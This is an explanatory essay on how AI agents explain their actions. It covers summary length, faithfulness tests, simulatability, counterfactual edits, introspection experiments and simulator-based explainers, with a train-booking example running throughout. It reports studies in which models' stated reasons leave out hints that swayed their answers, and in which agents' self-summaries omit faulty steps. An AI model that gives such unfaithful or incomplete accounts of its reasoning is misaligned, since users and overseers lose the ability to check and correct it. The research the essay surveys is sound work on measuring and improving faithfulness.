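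Other experiments have found no harm from added detail. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025) showed 271 people recruited online how five imaginary friends had rated ten restaurants. A program then recommended a restaurant using a rule such as "pick the highest total rating". Participants received no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or that sentence plus a bar chart. They answered six questions of three kinds, and the table shows the share they answered correctly.

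| Question | No explanation | Sentence | Sentence and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which restaurant will the program recommend? | 73% | 81% | 74% |
| What change would alter the recommendation? | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Is this recommendation correct? | 82% | 91% | 84% |

The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on overall scores or on how well people felt they understood the program. Participants with the chart took about as long as the others.

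This result is compatible with the evidence of harm, because the studies tested different things. The most complex explanation in the restaurant study was a sentence and a chart, which people could ignore. The alien experiments made participants work through up to ten lines of rules and found that this mainly slowed them down. Bussone and colleagues looked at reliance on the software's advice, which the restaurant study did not measure. The restaurant study also told participants, in its questions about errors, that there might be an error, whereas a user reading an agent's report gets no such warning.

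Participants in the restaurant study also had little need for an explanation, because they saw the full table of ratings and had practised on six examples. Without an explanation, they judged 82% of the recommendations correctly. Waterschoot and Tintarev suggest that people stopped looking for information once they had enough. They also note that more complex explanations were harmful in work by Kaur and colleagues, and think the interactive features of those explanations may account for the difference. The restaurant study is good evidence that a small, optional addition does not confuse people, but it can't show what happens when an explanation runs to several pages.

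### Full lists and summaries

Agents make the problem of length much worse. The longest set of rules in the alien experiments had ten lines, while an agent's log can have hundreds. Suppose that the bicycle shop's agent takes 120 steps to compare suppliers and place an order. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

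1 − 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 11%,

or about the same as in the earlier example. At 3.5 seconds a line, roughly the pace that Narayanan and colleagues measured, reading all 120 steps would take seven minutes. That is $3.50 of the owner's time, against an expected saving of about $2.80 if she catches half of the errors. The true cost is probably higher, because the measured pace comes from short, tidy rules and from people who had passed a test on them.

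A summary shortens an explanation but can leave out the step that went wrong. Six steps chosen at random from the 120 would include any particular faulty step only 5% of the time. A careful selection could do far better, but it could also do worse, because the faulty step often looks routine. "I searched for trains, chose the cheapest and paid" is a sensible summary of the Leeds booking, but it omits the setting that caused the mistake. If the agent had recognised that the setting mattered, it would probably have changed it. An agent that summarises its own work is therefore likely to leave out what it overlooked.

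A summary can also hide that something is missing. A user who gives up halfway through a log knows that she hasn't read the rest, but after reading a three-line summary she may feel that she has seen everything important.

One way to limit both problems is to build the summary around the user's request and not around the agent's steps. The traveller asked for a train on Friday, before noon, at the lowest price. A summary could take each of these in turn and state how the agent had checked it:

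- **Friday:** the ticket is for this Friday.
- **Before noon:** the train arrives before noon.
- **Lowest price:** cheapest of the six direct trains; trains with a change not checked.

The summary's length would depend on how much the user had asked for, not on how many steps the agent had taken. A summary based on her request would miss things she never mentioned, such as refunds, so it would need a separate line for consequences she could not reverse. It would also depend on a person or program noticing that the search had been limited to direct trains.

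Even a short record can be unclear. Most travellers would not understand the log entry `direct=1(default)`, for example. When several agents share a task, their notes to one another could be just as terse, because the work can continue without a person understanding them. Putting such notes into plain words makes them longer. The sentence that explained the log entry to the traveller had 21 words, so explaining all 120 steps in the bicycle order at that length would take about 2,500 words.

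## Whether a model's stated reasons match what drove its choice

A short, plain explanation can still be unfaithful. The Leeds agent might say that it chose the 8:15 to leave some spare time before noon when it had really taken the first train on the page. A tester could check this by repeating the search with the results in a different order. If the agent again books the train at the top, now a different one, it was following the order of the list. If it still gives spare time before noon as its reason, its explanation is unfaithful.

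### Changing one thing

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how to test whether an explanation is faithful, using a question about why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Suppose a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but switches to "to take credit" when the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. Nothing else changed, so the added word caused the switch. The model's explanation for its new answer is unfaithful if it leaves out the secrecy, even if it sounds sensible.

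*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' explanations mention hints that influence their answers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions that contained a hint towards one answer. In one version, the right answer to every worked example was option A, and in another, the user suggested an answer. Hints towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the wrong answer hinted at, and only one mentioned the hint.

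In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test on models that write a reasoning trace before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Some newer models acknowledge hints more often. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run, and found that they acknowledged hints placed in a question's metadata 69.9% of the time. For hints that involved breaking a rule, the rates were 77.7% when the hint concerned the grading of the answer and 79.4% when it involved unethical information. The study had predicted that hints about grading would be among the least acknowledged. It also found a spread of 50 percentage points in acknowledgment rates, which it attributes to the model family, the training approach and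 the type of hint. The models differ from those tested in 2025, so the higher rates don't prove that models in general have become more honest about hints. Even at a rate of 79%, a model would leave out about one influential hint in five, and a reader couldn't tell which explanations were incomplete.

Tests based on planted hints are yielding fewer usable cases for the strongest commercial models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests only work when a hint sways the model, which happens less often as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. A model that ignores planted hints may still misreport its ordinary reasons, and these tests can't detect that.

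### Influence and mention

The rates above cover only cases where the change affected the answer. A model could score 100% by mentioning every detail of every question, even though its explanations would be useless. A better measure also counts cases where the change had no effect.

Each trial then has two values. Influence, I, is 1 if the change altered the answer and 0 if it didn't. Mention, M, is 1 if the explanation cites the change and 0 if it doesn't. The measure, which Cheah and colleagues take from earlier work and call Phi-CCT, is the correlation between the two over many trials:

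Phi-CCT = Corr(I, M)

The score is 1 when a model mentions exactly the changes that affected its choice, and 0 when what it mentions is unrelated to what affected its choice. In this invented example, a model goes through 100 trials.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Didn't change the answer | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

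For a table with two rows and two columns, the correlation is the product of the cells where influence and mention agree, minus the product of the other two, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

(30 × 40 − 10 × 20) / √(40 × 60 × 50 × 50) ≈ 0.41

The model disclosed 30 of the 40 changes that mattered, or 75%. But 20 of its 50 mentions were of changes that had made no difference, so a reader who believed its mentions would be wrong 40% of the time. Without these 20 false mentions, the disclosure rate would still be 75%, but the correlation would be 0.80.

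The correlation also depends on how often the changes affect the answer. Suppose only 4 of the 100 changes had altered the answer, and the model still mentioned 75% of the influential changes and a third of the others. The correlation would fall to about 0.17, although the model's explanations would be no less candid. Cheah and colleagues avoid this problem by using equal numbers of influential and harmless changes. Scores are hard to compare between studies with different proportions of influential changes.

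Even when the score is high, the test can miss a lot, because it covers only what the tester thought to change. In the Leeds booking, a tester who varied the date, the price and the order of the trains would not discover that the "direct trains only" setting had decided the outcome. The test can also miss a real cause when a second cause is enough to produce the same choice. If the 8:15 is both the first train in the list and the cheapest, moving it down the list might change nothing, because the agent would still choose it on price alone.

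To detect whether an explanation mentioned the inserted word, Cheah and colleagues used a program that looks for forms of that word, and two of their own examples show it making mistakes. In the first, the odd word "tutorially" in one answer option made a model choose a different option. After training, the model repeated the word in passing in its explanation, without indicating that it had affected the choice. The program counted this as faithful. In the second, the inserted word was "smilingly", and the model wrote that the idea of smiling was new and made the conclusion uncertain. A reader would count that as a disclosure, but the program didn't, apparently because the exact word was missing.

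### Predicting the next answer

Another test is whether an explanation helps readers predict what the model will do in similar cases, as it should if it gives the model's real reasons. This property is called simulatability. If the Leeds agent had explained that it compares only direct trains, the traveller could have predicted that it would also miss a cheap connection to Bristol. The claim about time before noon would have led her to expect early trains, and she would often have been wrong.

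Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models in this way, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. For example, a model read a short description of a patient with chest pain, decided whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. A second model, the predictor, then read about another patient who differed in at most two details, such as age and blood pressure. It predicted the first model's answer for the new patient twice, once without the explanation and once with it.

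The simulatability gain is the difference in the predictor's accuracy. Since there is less room to improve on a high score than on a low one, the researchers divide the gain by the largest improvement possible, which gives the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (Acc(with exp) − Acc(without exp)) / (1 − Acc(without exp))

An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made predictions less accurate. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% without explanations to 82.05% with them. That is a gain of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is about 0.35.

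The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering health, income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictor, with absolute gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Normalised gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the predictor's mistakes.

Larger models did not always explain themselves better. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose with every step in size, from 11.0% for the smallest model to 35.6% for the largest. The Gemma 3 family also tended upwards, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, less than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 33.8%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability. Letting a model reason more before it answered made little difference.

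In the Qwen 3 family, the explanations written for users also helped predictors more than the reasoning traces did. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the result fits the evidence that extra length makes information harder to find. It also suggests that users who can't see the raw reasoning may be losing less than it seems.

The averages include some serious failures. The researchers classed between about 6% and 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 let it continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men, which the stated principle could not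 explain.

The wider results mostly don't support the idea that models hide their prejudices, though such cases might suggest it. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to a task. However, the normalised gain was much lower for the moral dilemmas (6.0%) than for predicting diabetes (42.8%), and several small models had negative scores on the dilemmas.

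It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the model explaining itself. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families also lost little. The other model can't have reported the first model's reasoning, so most of the benefit seems to come from any sensible account of why someone would give that answer. The small remaining advantage of a model's own explanations may mean models have some access to their internal states.

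### Models and people as predictors

All five predictors in the Mayne study were language models, so the study can't show that the explanations would help a human user. With the explanations, the two stronger predictors improved by about 5 percentage points and the three weaker ones by 11 or 12. All five tended to predict that the answer would change when it didn't, and the explanations partly corrected this bias. A person with different biases might benefit more, less or not at all.

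*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) had 28 human participants, all volunteers studying for bachelor's, master's or doctoral degrees. Most used language models often, and 18 described themselves as very familiar with them, but only two had in-depth knowledge of explainable AI. They were probably better prepared than most people who use agents.

Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer to it, and a follow-up question. They had to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, whatever they thought the right answer was, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They did this first without seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then after seeing it.

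The explanations raised the accuracy of participants' predictions from 61.4% to 63.4%, where random guessing would score about 50%. With 100 predictions for each of seven types of follow-up question, the gain was 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Yet participants became much more confident in their predictions, with average confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38.

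Participants' comments suggest that they predicted GPT-4's answers well when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, after reading that some programmes give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, one participant inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about students who are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained persuasive details that had no bearing on the next answer. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how people could abandon a correct prediction after reading an explanation.

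The same paper also used two language models as predictors, and their measured improvement was far larger. GPT-4's explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by 22 to 39 percentage points, depending on the type of question and explanation. This was mostly because the explanations made it more willing to guess, much as they made the students more confident. Hong and Roth counted declining to guess as a wrong answer, and both models declined much less often with an explanation. On the questions it did answer, the weaker model's accuracy changed by only −3 to +7 points.

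The model and the students also agreed on only about 60% of their predictions for the same questions. On this evidence, language models are a poor substitute for people in such tests. This doesn't refute the positive result from Mayne and colleagues, who used newer models, different tasks and predictors that always had to answer. But the students were the only people in either study, and they became much more confident while their accuracy rose by two points.

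### What would have changed the answer

Counterfactual explanations describe what would have led to a different result. A rejected borrower might learn, for example, that an extra £3,000 of income would have been enough for approval. Anyone with access to the model can test such an explanation by making the change and running the model again.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this check on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model first classified a text, for instance as a positive or negative film review. It then had to edit the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change, and classify the edited version. The edit counted as a faithful explanation if the answer changed.

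Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success and an increase of about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the flat trend that Mayne and colleagues found among commercial models. The ten models here were older, and the smallest had about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so most of the improvement may have come below the size at which making a model larger stops helping.

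The researchers also compared this with a way of asking in which the model first had to identify the evidence behind its answer and then edit that evidence. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human readers had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. Judging the explanations by how closely they resembled human ones would therefore have favored the less faithful version.

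An edit that changes the model's answer is still weak evidence about how it made the original decision. Replacing "dull" with "gripping" throughout a review would probably change any reader's verdict, but the model may have relied on something else, such as the low star rating at the end. A change can be enough to alter the answer even if the model hasn't identified what mattered most.

No users took part in this study, but the format would suit the traveller well. If the agent said, "I would have booked the 9:05 if you had allowed a change of train," she would know which instruction to alter. She could also test this explanation by altering that instruction and repeating the search.

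### Training models to give faithful explanations

If researchers can score an explanation for faithfulness, they can also train a model to score higher. Cheah and colleagues did this with two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters. They added either a random word to prompts, such as "secretly" or "tutorially", or a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A."

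The method has five steps:

1. The model answers each question in its original form and again with the change. If the two answers differ, the change was influential.
2. The researchers select equal numbers of influential and harmless changes, so that a model can't do well by always mentioning the change or never mentioning it.
3. In a new conversation, the model sees the changed question and the answer to it, and writes 16 different explanations.
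4. A program gives an explanation 1 point if it mentions an influential change or leaves out a harmless one, and 0 points otherwise.
5. The training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write explanations like those that scored above the average of the 16.

The first four rows of results below are correlations between influence and mention. "Similar questions" come from the two training datasets but were not used in training. "New tasks" come from two other datasets.

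| Model and type of change | Similar questions, before and after | New tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, extra word | 0.05 to 0.54 | −0.07 to 0.07 |
| Qwen, extra word | 0.21 to 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Llama, hint | 0.04 to 0.66 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Qwen, hint | 0.06 to 0.61 | 0.05 to 0.69 |

Training worked on similar questions. On new tasks, it worked well for Qwen with hints and moderately for Llama with hints, but the scores for extra words stayed close to zero. Only one of the four rows fits Cheah and colleagues' description of the skill as generalising well to new datasets.

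Training on one type of change also helped little with the other. The researchers highlight one exception, a score of 0.178 for Llama, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which type of change the model was trained on. Qwen showed no such effect.

The hints may have been easier because they allow a shortcut. They always favoured a wrong answer, and the model could see both the hint and its own answer when it wrote the explanation. If the two matched, the hint had probably caused the answer, so a model could learn to mention hints only then, without knowing how it had decided. A random word offers no such clue. The researchers also looked for two other shortcuts. They found that explanations became shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence, but they did not find that the model copied more of the question to be sure of including the right word.

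A model that relied on this shortcut would still be useful to users. If an agent recommends a hotel because the user's sister praised it, its explanation should mention the sister, however the model worked out that she mattered. But the user couldn't assume that the agent would report influences as reliably when they were of a kind absent from its training, such as a hotel's position in a list.

Another problem with the scores is that the labels for which changes were influential came from the model before training. Training can alter a model's answers as well as its explanations, so some labels may be outdated, and Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the improvement. They didn't measure whether the models became worse at the tasks, or ask people whether the new explanations were easier to understand. Short explanations with fewer irrelevant details might suit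 a layperson, but the researchers warn that such explanations may also leave out context a person needs to oversee the model.

### Whether people can act on an explanation

Herrewijnen and colleagues give three main reasons to doubt that the usual tests of faithfulness suit language models. First, a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a changed answer isn't always caused by a change in the question. Second, models are sensitive to trivial details such as a missing comma. Third, many tests delete the words that an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes, but a model can often answer from what it learned in training. Some models still classify a text as positive or negative after all the emotional words are removed.

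The first objection is fair, but inconsistent answers account for less than half of the shortfall in two models that Mayne and colleagues tested. They had each model answer the same questions many times and used how often its answers changed to calculate the highest normalised gain any predictor could reach. The limit was 77.8% for a Qwen model and 91.0% for a Gemma model, while the actual gains were about 35% for both.

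The objection about commas seems weaker. If a comma changes the answer, an explanation that cites only substantive reasons is incomplete and should score lower on the test. But this sensitivity makes it harder to tell whether an inserted word mattered because of its meaning or merely because it disrupted the sentence. Researchers could check this by inserting words irrelevant to the question and counting how often the answer changes.

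Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that if deleting words leaves a model's answer unchanged, this may show that the explanation was unfaithful. They also warn that artificial texts can make models behave oddly. That warning applies to the extra words in the training study and to the edited reviews, which the models wrote themselves. It applies much less to the Mayne study, which took most of its cases from real records and deleted nothing. Simulatability is the test that best withstands the position paper's objections, though the paper mentions it only in a footnote, as an idea rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

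Herrewijnen and colleagues also propose judging explanations by their actionability, meaning whether people can act on them. A medical system could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor could then assess the explanation as an argument, regardless of what happened inside the model. They want actionability to complement faithfulness, not replace it, because they think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

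Whether an agent's stated reasons need to match what drove its choice depends on what the user is deciding. If an agent tells a traveller that the 8:15 is the cheapest direct train and that the ticket is non-refundable, she can check both statements and use them to decide whether to buy it, even if the agent picked the train because it was at the top of the page. But if she is deciding whether to let the agent book next month's trip without asking her, she needs to know how it really chooses. A true statement about this ticket could then mislead her if it played no part in the agent's choice.

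Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest measuring whether explanations lead to more accurate decisions, better-judged confidence and fewer harmful cases of people overruling a correct system, though they report no experiment of their own. These measures are sensible because they don't rely on users' opinions of an explanation.

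## Whether a model can observe its own workings, and what outside explainers add

The traveller can ask the agent how it really chooses, but the agent can answer correctly only if it has some way of finding out. People often have no way of finding out how they make their own choices.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, interviewers asked passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and nearly everyone said no when asked whether it might have played a part.

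Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't observe what caused a choice. When asked why they prefer a product, people think of something that would usually make a person prefer it, much as an onlooker would, and sincerely give that as their reason.

The Leeds agent would be like the shoppers if it picked the first train on the page and then gave spare time before noon as its reason. This account would also explain why, in the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations from another model were almost as useful as a model's own.

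But models are much easier to study than shoppers. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced the group but not which individuals it had swayed, because a shopper can't make the same choice afresh with the stockings in a different order. A researcher can run a model again from the same starting point. Researchers can also set a particular internal state in a model and then ask the model about it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that they cannot do this with a person.

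The shoppers' mistake also doesn't show whether models have self-knowledge. A language model learned the phrase "I chose it because" from text that people wrote, so it could use the phrase fluently whether or not it had any access to how it chose.

### Knowledge that an observer lacks

The shoppers did know some things that the interviewers didn't, such as whether they were hungry. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger to explain what philosophers call privileged access. A hungry person knows directly that she is hungry, while everyone else has to infer it from her face, her words or a medical measurement. A language model has privileged access to a fact if it can work out the fact because its internal states contain it, and an observer who sees only the model's input and output text can't reliably do so. Introspection here means using this access to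 report on internal states, rather than inferring them from visible behaviour.

A model can describe itself correctly without observing its own workings. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their word choices are. Comsa and Shanahan found in 2025 that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Aoki and colleagues, tested this further. The model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as accurately. The first model was apparently judging the style of its own writing, as any reader could.

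Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar weakness in a more technical test. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by a model's internal activity while reading them, then had the model guess the group of new sentences from examples. It did well, which they took as evidence of introspection. But the sentences described good and bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her, so the model could succeed by judging the behaviour. When Singh and colleagues instead grouped sentences by an arbitrary pattern in the activity, their meaning no longer helped, and accuracy fell to roughly what a model would get by always guessing the larger group.

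### Predicting one's own answers

One of the two main tests of introspection builds the outside observer into the experiment. Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced it in *Looking Inward* (2024):

1. The researchers collect a model's answers to many prompts.
2. They train the model to predict features of the answers it would give in hypothetical situations.
3. They train a second model on the first model's answers, so that it has the same evidence about the first model's behaviour.
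4. Both models predict the first model's answers to new prompts.

Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. The first model therefore seems to have information about itself that its past behaviour doesn't reveal.

As they acknowledge, a model could get this advantage by simulating itself. It would work out its answer internally and then read off the feature in question, such as whether the answer begins with a vowel. Singh and colleagues accept that this is privileged access, since an outsider can't run the same simulation from the prompt alone, but they don't count it as introspection in the strong sense. An agent with this ability could tell the traveller that it would pick the 8:15 again, which would be useful to her but wouldn't explain the choice.

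### Detecting an inserted concept

The other main test changes something inside the model and asks whether it noticed. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of stages called layers. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, showed in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) that Claude models could sometimes report a change to these numbers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two of the largest models that anyone can download. It works like this:

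1. The researchers record the model's activations for a prompt about a concept, such as bread, and subtract its activations for neutral prompts. The difference, a list of numbers v, stands for the concept.
2. They tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials.
3. In an injection trial, they change the activations h at one layer to h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection. In a control trial, they change nothing.
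4. They ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

The Claude models Lindsey tested sometimes detected the injection and occasionally named the concept. According to Ferrara, the versions in public use gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. The table shows what Lederman and Mahowald found with 821 concepts. The lowest and highest figures in each range come from different layers.

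| Model | Noticed an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These percentages leave out garbled and off-topic answers, which strong injections often produced. With so few control trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

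An injection might also make a model answer yes to any question. At many layers, Qwen reported an injection in another model about as often as in itself. At one of the better layers, the strongest injections led it to report the feeling of having hands in 29% of trials and, in 16%, to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it detected its own injections, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains after these controls.

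### What the model detects

The models were much worse at identifying the injected concept. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald found no relation between its wrong guesses and the right answers, though there should have been one if Qwen had some vague access to the concept.

Some of the correct answers may not have involved access either, because injecting the concept "bread" also makes a model more likely to talk about bread. When the researchers stopped injecting before the model began its answer, it named the concept far less often. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people can notice that something unusual has happened and then make up what it was.

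Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect the injection itself. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true in the same trials, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model detected. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without any change to its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, frequently reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models had to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no intervention, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injection, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

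Singh and colleagues also want evidence that part of the model represents the model's states as its own, which even a perfect score wouldn't provide. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, and it would often be right, but few people would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues don't offer a direct test of this condition, and they say the evidence will ultimately have to come from inside the models.

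Ferrara tested eight smaller models, with between half a billion and 15 billion parameters, and found no ability to report when he had altered them. Their score, the chance that a model's answers rank an altered run above an unaltered one, was 0.5007, and guessing gives 0.5. Yet in the two models for which he had calibrated the strength of the changes, the activations contained usable evidence, and a simple program that read them detected the changes with 75% and 96% accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but reported lower confidence when Ferrara had altered it. Another, which he trained for the task, correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials.

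*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed reply to the sceptics. It looked for the parts of a model that produce such reports. The models saw a text with ten numbered or lettered words. The researchers injected a concept at one of these words or nowhere, and the model had to give the word's label or answer "none". The text was the same either way, and only the first symbol of the answer counted, so the model couldn't get clues from its own writing. Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time.

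| Model | Gave the right position | Reported a change when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

These averages cover six ways of labelling the words, and results varied widely between them. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama reported a non-existent change 87% of the time. The researchers also used the layer and strength that worked best for each model, and only the 300 concepts that model had located most accurately in earlier trials. These choices probably explain part of the contrast with Ferrara's results, since the models were similar in size.

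Zou and colleagues then traced the reports to attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In each model, 32 "gate" heads, about 3% to 4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it gave. To show this, the researchers combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one word with the router heads' output from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads' output came from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even if the router heads still carried the location.

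This is good evidence that the reports depend on the injection and not on a general tendency to say yes. Random disturbances of the same size didn't lead the models to the right position, and putting the concept's name in the text mostly didn't either. Zou and colleagues answer the objection that the models only detect anomalies by arguing that detecting a change inside oneself is introspection, provided that the report depends on the change and isn't a direct translation of it into an answer. This is partly a disagreement about what "introspection" means. Their experiment doesn't show the kind of self-representation that Singh and colleagues ask for. It also can't show that a model knows what was injected, because the models only had to say where the change was.

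### Asking an agent "why did you do that?"

The injection experiments don't resemble ordinary actions. An injected concept is an artificial disturbance, sometimes strong enough to garble the model's answer, whereas the agent detected no problem when it made the Leeds booking. To explain the booking, the agent would have to identify which part of its internal activity at the time had changed the outcome. Noticing and naming an inserted concept such as "bread" doesn't require this.

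Besides, the main cause of the traveller's problem was a setting on the website, not anything inside the agent. An agent with perfect introspection could have truthfully reported that it compared the prices of six trains and chose the cheapest, but it still could not have told the traveller about the £41 train.

The evidence closest to the traveller's question concerns preferences. For *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose items such as fridges and holidays for 100 imaginary people. Each person gave random weights to five features, and the training examples included the choices but never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked how heavily the model weighed each feature. The answers correlated with the weights behind the model's choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, as Singh and colleagues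 report. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised both correlations to about 0.75 for new kinds of choice. The models couldn't have relied on common sense for these answers, because the weights were random.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of different sizes. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to describe its choices accurately. The figures for it at two points in training show how far the two skills can separate:

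| Point in training | Choices match the intended weights | Reports match the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations between the models' reports and their choices. In two of the smaller models the correlation was negative, so their descriptions tended to be the opposite of how they chose. A user who judged the early version by its choices would have had little reason to doubt its explanations, which were mostly wrong.

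Atkinson and colleagues also found an internal sign of accurate reporting. They measured which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two overlapped more in models whose reports were accurate, with a similarity score of 0.34 against 0.08. This suggests the accurate models drew on the same stored preferences for both tasks. An auditor could run such a check without reading the reports, but would need access to the model's internals, which users of commercial agents don't have.

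These results are promising for a traveller who is deciding whether to let the agent book on its own next month. They are less useful for explaining why it made one particular booking. Plunkett and colleagues note that a model may retrieve a stored fact about its preferences without observing any decision. For now, she should treat "I chose it because" as a possibly well-informed guess, which a tester could check with the influence-and-mention test. It would be more useful to ask which trains the agent compared, because the answer can be checked against the log.

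### Rerunning the situation in a simulator

An explainer outside the agent doesn't depend on the agent's self-knowledge, but it needs its own evidence. AXIS, the system presented in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), gets this evidence from a simulator. It explains the behaviour of self-driving cars by having a language model rerun a traffic situation with something changed.

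In one scenario, car 1 cuts in front of car 0 and slows down to turn right, and car 0 moves to the left lane. A user asks why. The language model receives a description of the scene and sends commands to the simulator, one at a time. It can add or remove a car, change how a car behaves, or look up what a car was doing at a given moment. After each result, it revises its explanation.

| Command | Result | Conclusion |
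|---|---|---|
| `remove(1)` | Without car 1, car 0 stays in its lane. | Car 0 was responding to car 1. |
| `whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40)` | If car 0 keeps to its lane from time 40, both cars continue in the same lane. | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient. |
| `what(1, 40)` | Car 1 was changing lanes to the right. | Car 1 was merging into car 0's lane. |
| `what(2, 60)` | Car 2 was giving way. | Car 2 had no influence. |

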